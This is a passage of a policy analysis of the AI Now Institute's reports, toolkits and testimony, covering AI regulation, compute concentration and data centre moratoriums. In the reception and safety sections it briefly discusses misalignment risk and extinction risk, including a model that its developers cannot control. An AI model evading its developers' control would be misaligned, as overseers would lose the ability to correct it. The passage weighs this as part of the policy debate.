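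The report's political advice has aged better than its technical claims. It described data centres as a promising subject for local campaigns. In November 2026 US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Nothing ties those votes to the report.

### Who regulates AI, and who must prove it safe

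In 2018 the institute wanted each sector's existing regulator to audit and monitor AI. Companies would have to open their systems to inspection, but regulators would be mostly responsible for finding faults.

By 2023 Kak and Myers West wanted to put the burden on companies to show that their products were fit for release, and to ban some uses whatever the evidence. In 2019, for example, the institute had proposed banning emotion recognition only in important decisions, but the 2023 report said that nobody should ever deploy it. The report also relied more on privacy, consumer and competition agencies, whose powers cover many sectors.

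In 2025 Brennan and colleagues applied the burden of proof at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished product. The duties would fall on the company that makes a model, the company that builds a product on it, and the employer or agency that uses the product. A hospital regulator is well placed to check the organization using the product, but not the company that made the model. They would also keep foundation models out of military, nuclear and power grid systems until the models pass established safety engineering tests. They brought back independent testing as a requirement, alongside bans. Enforcement was a problem because in January 2025 only the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were known to have staff able to investigate AI, and both teams had since shrunk.

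The institute began moving in this direction at NYU, with the conditional halt on "black box" systems it called for in 2017 and the partial ban it proposed in 2019. After 2022, its demands covered the whole industry, and it began to rely on agencies like the FTC. The directors' work at the FTC explains these changes better than the institute's new legal status does.

Legislators have so far gone furthest with audits, which the institute trusted less than requiring approval before release. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A US Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but Congress has not passed it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

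### Authors, contributors and readers

The Landscape reports have fewer named authors than the later annual reports and draw on more campaigners. The 2023 report is 103 pages long, with a separate 11-page summary (Price, 2023, *AI Now Institute Releases 2023 Landscape Report*).

| | Annual reports, 2016–2019 | Landscape report, 2023 | Landscape report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Four in 2017, sixteen in 2019 | Two | Three |
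| Length | 25 to 100 pages | 103 pages | 122 pages, with endnotes |
| Outside contributors | Workshop experts in the early years | 18 people thanked for feedback | 47 people from other organisations |
| Recommendations | Lists of ten or twelve from 2017 | Four priorities and seven areas for action | Five-part roadmap with detailed proposals |
| Intended readers | Policymakers and researchers, with industry in 2018 and advocates in 2019 | Regulators, advocates and the public | Community organisers, policymakers and the public |

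In 2025 Brennan and colleagues thanked people from the union National Nurses United, the organising groups Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and the Athena Coalition, and campaign groups such as Public Citizen and MediaJustice. Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote the section on labour. These contributors know how AI affects workers and neighbourhoods, but most already share the institute's aims. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute may be exceptions.

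### Reception and objections

Early notices of the 2023 report summarized it without judging it. NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, listed the report's four priorities in *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023), and Price, a librarian, reproduced the institute's summary. The more serious objections come from general debates about AI policy, and the report answers several of them.

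In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, shares in Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, fell nearly 17 percent in a day. Investors briefly expected cheaper AI to weaken the firms that supply its computing. Brennan and colleagues countered that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day because cheap models help companies that already have customers and products. They also expected lower costs to increase demand and so raise cloud companies' income. Kak and Myers West had argued in 2023 that users of open models still need expensive computing even when the code is published.

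Since then the objection has grown stronger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The leading model that anyone can download comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026). Such models trail the best closed ones by some months. Cheaper AI has made older capabilities widely available, but the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which the 2025 report named as leaders.

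Another objection is that strict rules favour large firms, which can afford to comply. In September 2022 ten industry associations led by BSA, a software trade group, opposed making developers of general-purpose AI liable under the European Union's AI Act. They said this would "severely impact open source development in Europe" and gave the example of a lone developer held responsible for uses nobody could foresee. Kak and Myers West called this a caricature, because only companies with vast resources were building such models. The 2025 report adds that well-designed rules help new companies by keeping competition fair.

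The authors partly share this worry because they think audits and risk assessments have tended to strengthen industry leaders. A small firm can obey a ban on emotion recognition at little cost, but proving that a model is safe costs much more, and the 2025 report opposes broad exemptions for any group of developers. The objection is therefore strongest against the institute's first priority, the burden of proof.

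Others think AI Now gives too little weight to dangers from advanced AI itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, to ask laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Kak and Myers West cited the letter as an example of anxiety that makes the technology seem more important than it is, and complained that energy was going to "far-off hypotheticals". In 2025 Brennan and colleagues added that warnings of extinction promote AI, encourage the race with China and have let companies help write their own safety standards.

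This argument about who benefits from the warnings does not show that they are false. The danger also looks less distant now. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed in October 2026 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low that July, but mainly because their capabilities were limited (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some of the institute's remedies, such as independent testing and a bar on unproven models in nuclear or military systems, make sense whether the worry is a careless company or a model that its developers cannot control.

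## Policy briefs, toolkits and testimony since 2023

The AI Now Institute published the two Landscape reports nearly 26 months apart, with papers on single issues in between. Its research index lists 14 items between August 2023 and April 2025, on subjects from computer chips to military AI. Five came out in August and September 2023, and the next appeared in March 2024. A later copy of the index lists five more between the 2025 Landscape report and late May 2026.

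Neither that index nor the AI Now Institute's announcements, which run to 13 November 2026, include a Landscape report for 2026. If the next report followed at the same interval as before, it would come out in August 2027, so the lack of one in 2026 does not mean the series has ended.

The AI Now Institute uses the label "policy brief" on its website mostly for things its staff have said or sent to public bodies. Of the eight items it has published under that label since becoming independent, four are testimony, two are submissions and one is a speech. The eighth, from April 2023, is an argument against leaving general-purpose AI out of the European Union's AI Act. The institute classes longer papers as research.

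In 2024 the institute published *AI Nationalism(s)*, on how governments support their AI industries, and then two collections on Europe's industrial policy. In spring 2026 it added healthcare as a research area and published the second part of *Uber for Nursing*, on gig work in hospitals. Katie Wells, a senior fellow who works on healthcare, testified to a House subcommittee on worker protection that June.

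The AI Now Institute describes its method as finding "actionable policy windows", setting out a long-term strategy, and acting with a broad coalition of allies. A policy window is a period when a decision is still open, such as while a legislature debates a bill or a council considers a building permit. The method depends on publishing before the decision is made. The institute's paper on computing power came out while competition authorities were studying the market. Its paper on drug regulation came out after Congress had stalled, and its data centre toolkit came out just as hundreds of towns were starting to write rules.

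### Who controls computing power

In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) examined who controls the computing power that large AI models need and what governments could do about it. They traced the supply chain from chip design through manufacturing and packaging to data centres, using company filings, news reports, academic papers and regulators' market studies rather than gathering new data.

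They found that a few companies dominated several stages. Nvidia led in chip design and the Taiwanese company TSMC in manufacturing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65 percent of the cloud computing market in early 2023. Of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, only about 325 to 1,400 could host an AI supercomputer.

AI developers made deals with cloud companies, often giving them shares in return. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic for a 10 percent stake, and Amazon later agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Even the largest firms ran short of computing power. Nvidia supplied scarce chips first to smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, in which it had invested $100 million, and Microsoft then rented computing power from CoreWeave.

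Vipra and Myers West's main proposal was to split these businesses up by separating cloud services from chip design and from AI development, and Nvidia's chips from CUDA, the software that developers use to program them. They also wanted cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms and regulators to stop mergers early. Other proposals were to ban noncompete agreements, which keep scarce engineers from changing jobs, and to stop companies from training AI on data they had collected from consumers for another purpose.

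The deals are good evidence that AI developers depend on cloud companies, but weaker evidence that a separation would help those developers. The cloud companies were selling them computing at deep discounts to win market share, and a separation could end those discounts.

Vipra and Myers West doubted that cheaper computing would solve the problem. They cited an OpenAI estimate that training a 2012 model took 44 times less computing in 2020 than it had originally, but they saw few signs that companies were seriously pursuing smaller models. Costs have since fallen, but this resolves their doubt only for older capabilities.

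By the time the paper came out, the FTC had finished an inquiry into cloud computing, and authorities in Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea had started or completed their own. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, later cited it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, though this is not evidence that any regulator acted on the paper.

### Lessons from drug regulation

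The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. In early 2023, when company leaders and regulators were calling for similar checks on AI, Kak and Myers West began the project that became the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* describes how it brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists for a "rapid deliberation".

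The group asked which parts of the FDA's approach would work for AI, without taking a position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It concluded that they fit finished applications best. A regulator can test whether a diagnostic tool is safe and does what the seller promises. For a foundation model, the regulator would have to identify in advance the possible harms of every later use, which may be impossible. The group thought financial regulation, which considers risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for these models. Its conclusions were more cautious than those of the 2025 Landscape report, which would make companies prove safety at every stage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had applied the FDA model to foundation models, where AI Now's experts thought it fitted least well.

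Approval before sale is powerful because a company earns nothing until it complies. Once a product is in use, recalls and lawsuits are harder to carry out and less effective. Approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, had written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute argued that AI policy had concentrated on harm and neglected whether products work at all. It wanted developers, at a minimum, to document their base models, including the training data.

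The paper acknowledges that industry fees pay for the FDA's reviews, that staff move between the agency and the companies, and that the cost of approval keeps out competitors. Opponents of AI licensing go further. The institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called it a recipe for "technological stagnation", and Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues against it.

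By July 2024 Kak and Myers West themselves thought that premarket enforcement of any kind was "a distant prospect". The opportunity for it had passed while they were working. The idea has since returned to Congress in the MONITOR Act, but nothing connects the bill to the paper.

### A menu for stopping data centres

Kate Brennan and Alli Finn published a draft of the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) on 3 December 2025 to tell residents and officials what to demand when a company proposes a data centre. They consulted dozens of community groups, technical experts and policymakers, collected existing local rules, and rated them from very strong to weak. Where they found no strong rule, they asked experts and advocates what a good one would require.

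Forty-four organisations endorsed the local and state recommendations, one of them only in part. The federal recommendations, which Brennan and Finn added in January 2026, did not go through the same review.

The toolkit argues that data centres usually cost a community more than they bring in. The few states that have calculated the return on their sales tax exemptions lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar. In Crook County, Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centres, property tax exemptions for companies cost $29 million in 2024. Meta had given the county's schools about $2 million over a decade. Much of the tax evidence comes from Good Jobs First, which monitors corporate subsidies and endorsed the toolkit.

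Brennan and Finn rank the local options by likely effectiveness. Bans and moratoriums come first, followed by permits that a council can later revoke. Agreements in which a developer promises benefits to the community come last. They say a moratorium should last at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. One of their strong examples is Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those above 12,500. They call Benton County, Arkansas, a weak example because it fines violators only $1,000.

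Their ranking of policies for states is less consistent. A summary table puts repealing tax incentives first and moratoriums seventh of nine, but the chapter on states opens with a moratorium. They also warn that state law can override a town's rules and that a local pause may push a project just across the county line.

Some demands go beyond land and water. Palantir, a surveillance technology company that works for ICE, buys Amazon's cloud services, so Brennan and Finn treat it as an "end user" of Amazon's data centres. Their reasoning connects a building permit to the institute's older concerns about surveillance, but a zoning board may have no power over how a tenant's customers use AI.

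In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Brookings makes the main objection, arguing that broadly written bans could harm the digital economy and cause large losses for some firms, and that legislators should therefore resist the impulse to stop the technology. Many of the toolkit's options, such as protection for electricity customers, would be consistent with that view, but Brennan and Finn say their main aim is to stop, slow and restrict construction.

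### Safety engineering and extinction risk

Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, leads its work on safety. That work began with *Safety and War*, on military AI, in June 2024. A paper on the risks of commercial AI in military use followed that October, and a report on how weaker safety rules endanger national security came out in April 2025. *Fission for Algorithms*, from November 2025, is about the weakening of nuclear regulation to serve AI. AI companies want nuclear power for their data centres, and in the toolkit the institute asks the federal government to reject AI as a reason to relax nuclear rules.

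Khlaaf argues that AI should meet the standards of other dangerous industries. In safety engineering, a developer works out how a system could fail in a particular use and has to show that such failures are rare enough. In a September 2026 article for Nature, she pointed to aviation and banking, where companies face independent oversight and meaningful penalties. That month, she told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest.

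That autumn the institute's staff also criticised claims that AI could cause human extinction. According to the institute's summary, Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "AI doomerism" has no basis in scientific work. He described calls from within the industry for regulation as attempts by companies to set their own standards. According to the institute's press page, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in WIRED in November and pointed to established risk assessment methods.

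Many researchers disagree. In 2023 leading scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes it in support of strict outside regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, has called for AI to undergo trials like those for drugs, and the institute quotes him in its own FDA paper. Milanov's point about motives may apply to some companies, but it does not explain why people outside the industry share the worry and want regulators with real power.

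The two sides also differ over what counts as evidence. Khlaaf asks for the kind of analysis engineers use for aircraft, where they can study known failures. Researchers who worry about extinction reply that nobody can wait for data on it, because no one would survive to collect the data. They can also point to outside evaluations, such as METR's review of Anthropic's models.

The FDA paper puts the institute in an awkward position. If nobody can list a foundation model's possible harms in advance, that is a good reason to keep such models out of weapons and reactors, as Khlaaf wants. But it also makes it harder to dismiss the worst harms on the grounds that nobody has yet demonstrated them.

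### Access, timing and influence

The institute has little trouble getting lawmakers to listen. On 21 May 2025 Kak told a House subcommittee that states were acting on AI where Congress would not, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025). A week earlier, Republicans on the full committee had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The Senate removed the ban that July, but Kak was one of many opponents. Two days before she spoke, a coalition of civil rights and consumer groups had objected to House leaders in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

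On 11 June 2026 Myers West argued before the Senate Banking Committee that borrowing for data centres was spreading risk to people who had never chosen to invest in AI (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2026). Large technology firms issued $121 billion in new debt in 2025. Some of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities, so it does not appear on the firms' balance sheets. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans had money in a fund that financed a Meta data centre in Louisiana. Myers West cited an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. She said that federal loans, land and subsidies already amounted to a bailout, which she asked Congress to investigate and stop.

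At about the same time, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which would have a federal office collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to Legis1. The bill fits the testimony closely, but Myers West did not mention it. She does cite Warren's questioning of the Trump administration in November 2025 about support for AI companies. Warren may have influenced Myers West as much as Myers West influenced her.

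Aashna Agarwal of the institute testified to the New York City Council on 7 October 2026. On 19 October the institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union hosted the People's AI Assembly, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani and former FTC chair Lina Khan appeared. Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data centre moratorium, according to a Gizmodo headline on the institute's press list. The state legislature had passed a bill for a one-year pause months earlier, according to Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026). The mayor had a friendly audience at the assembly, and there is no sign that the event changed his position.

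Judging by timing alone, the toolkit appears to have had the most effect on local rules. US localities had passed 28 data centre measures, from regulations to moratoriums, by December 2025, when the draft toolkit came out. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) puts the count a year later at close to 600. But opposition was growing before the toolkit, and Brennan and Finn themselves reported that it had already caused at least 13 data centres in Indiana to fail or be withdrawn.

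Officials also give other reasons for acting. Wittenberg's *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (2026) reports that the sponsor of a moratorium in Memphis said he proposed it after learning on social media that Elon Musk's company xAI was building a fourth data centre. The Seattle City Council credited "immense public outcry" in *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The same caution applies to the local votes against data centres in November 2026.

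The clearest example of the toolkit's use is a July 2026 memo for local officials, which Local Progress (2026) says it "adapted from" Brennan and Finn's work. Local Progress' earlier guide, *Data Centers Local Powers* (2026), lists the toolkit as a resource and advises officials to skip a moratorium if they can go straight to a ban. Because Local Progress had contributed to the toolkit and endorsed it, the memo is evidence that an ally found the toolkit useful, but it doesn't show that the toolkit persuaded anyone new.

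No known bill or ordinance uses the toolkit's text. This is weak evidence against its influence, because Brennan and Finn mostly point readers to rules that other places have written, so a council that took their advice might copy Groton's rules instead. Tracing an ordinance's wording to the toolkit became harder in September 2026, when Public Citizen, the Climate Justice Alliance and others launched a separate toolkit with legislative templates, according to Hill Heat's *Communities Take Charge* (2026). Public Citizen and the Climate Justice Alliance had also contributed to AI Now's version, so similar wording in a future ordinance could come from either toolkit.
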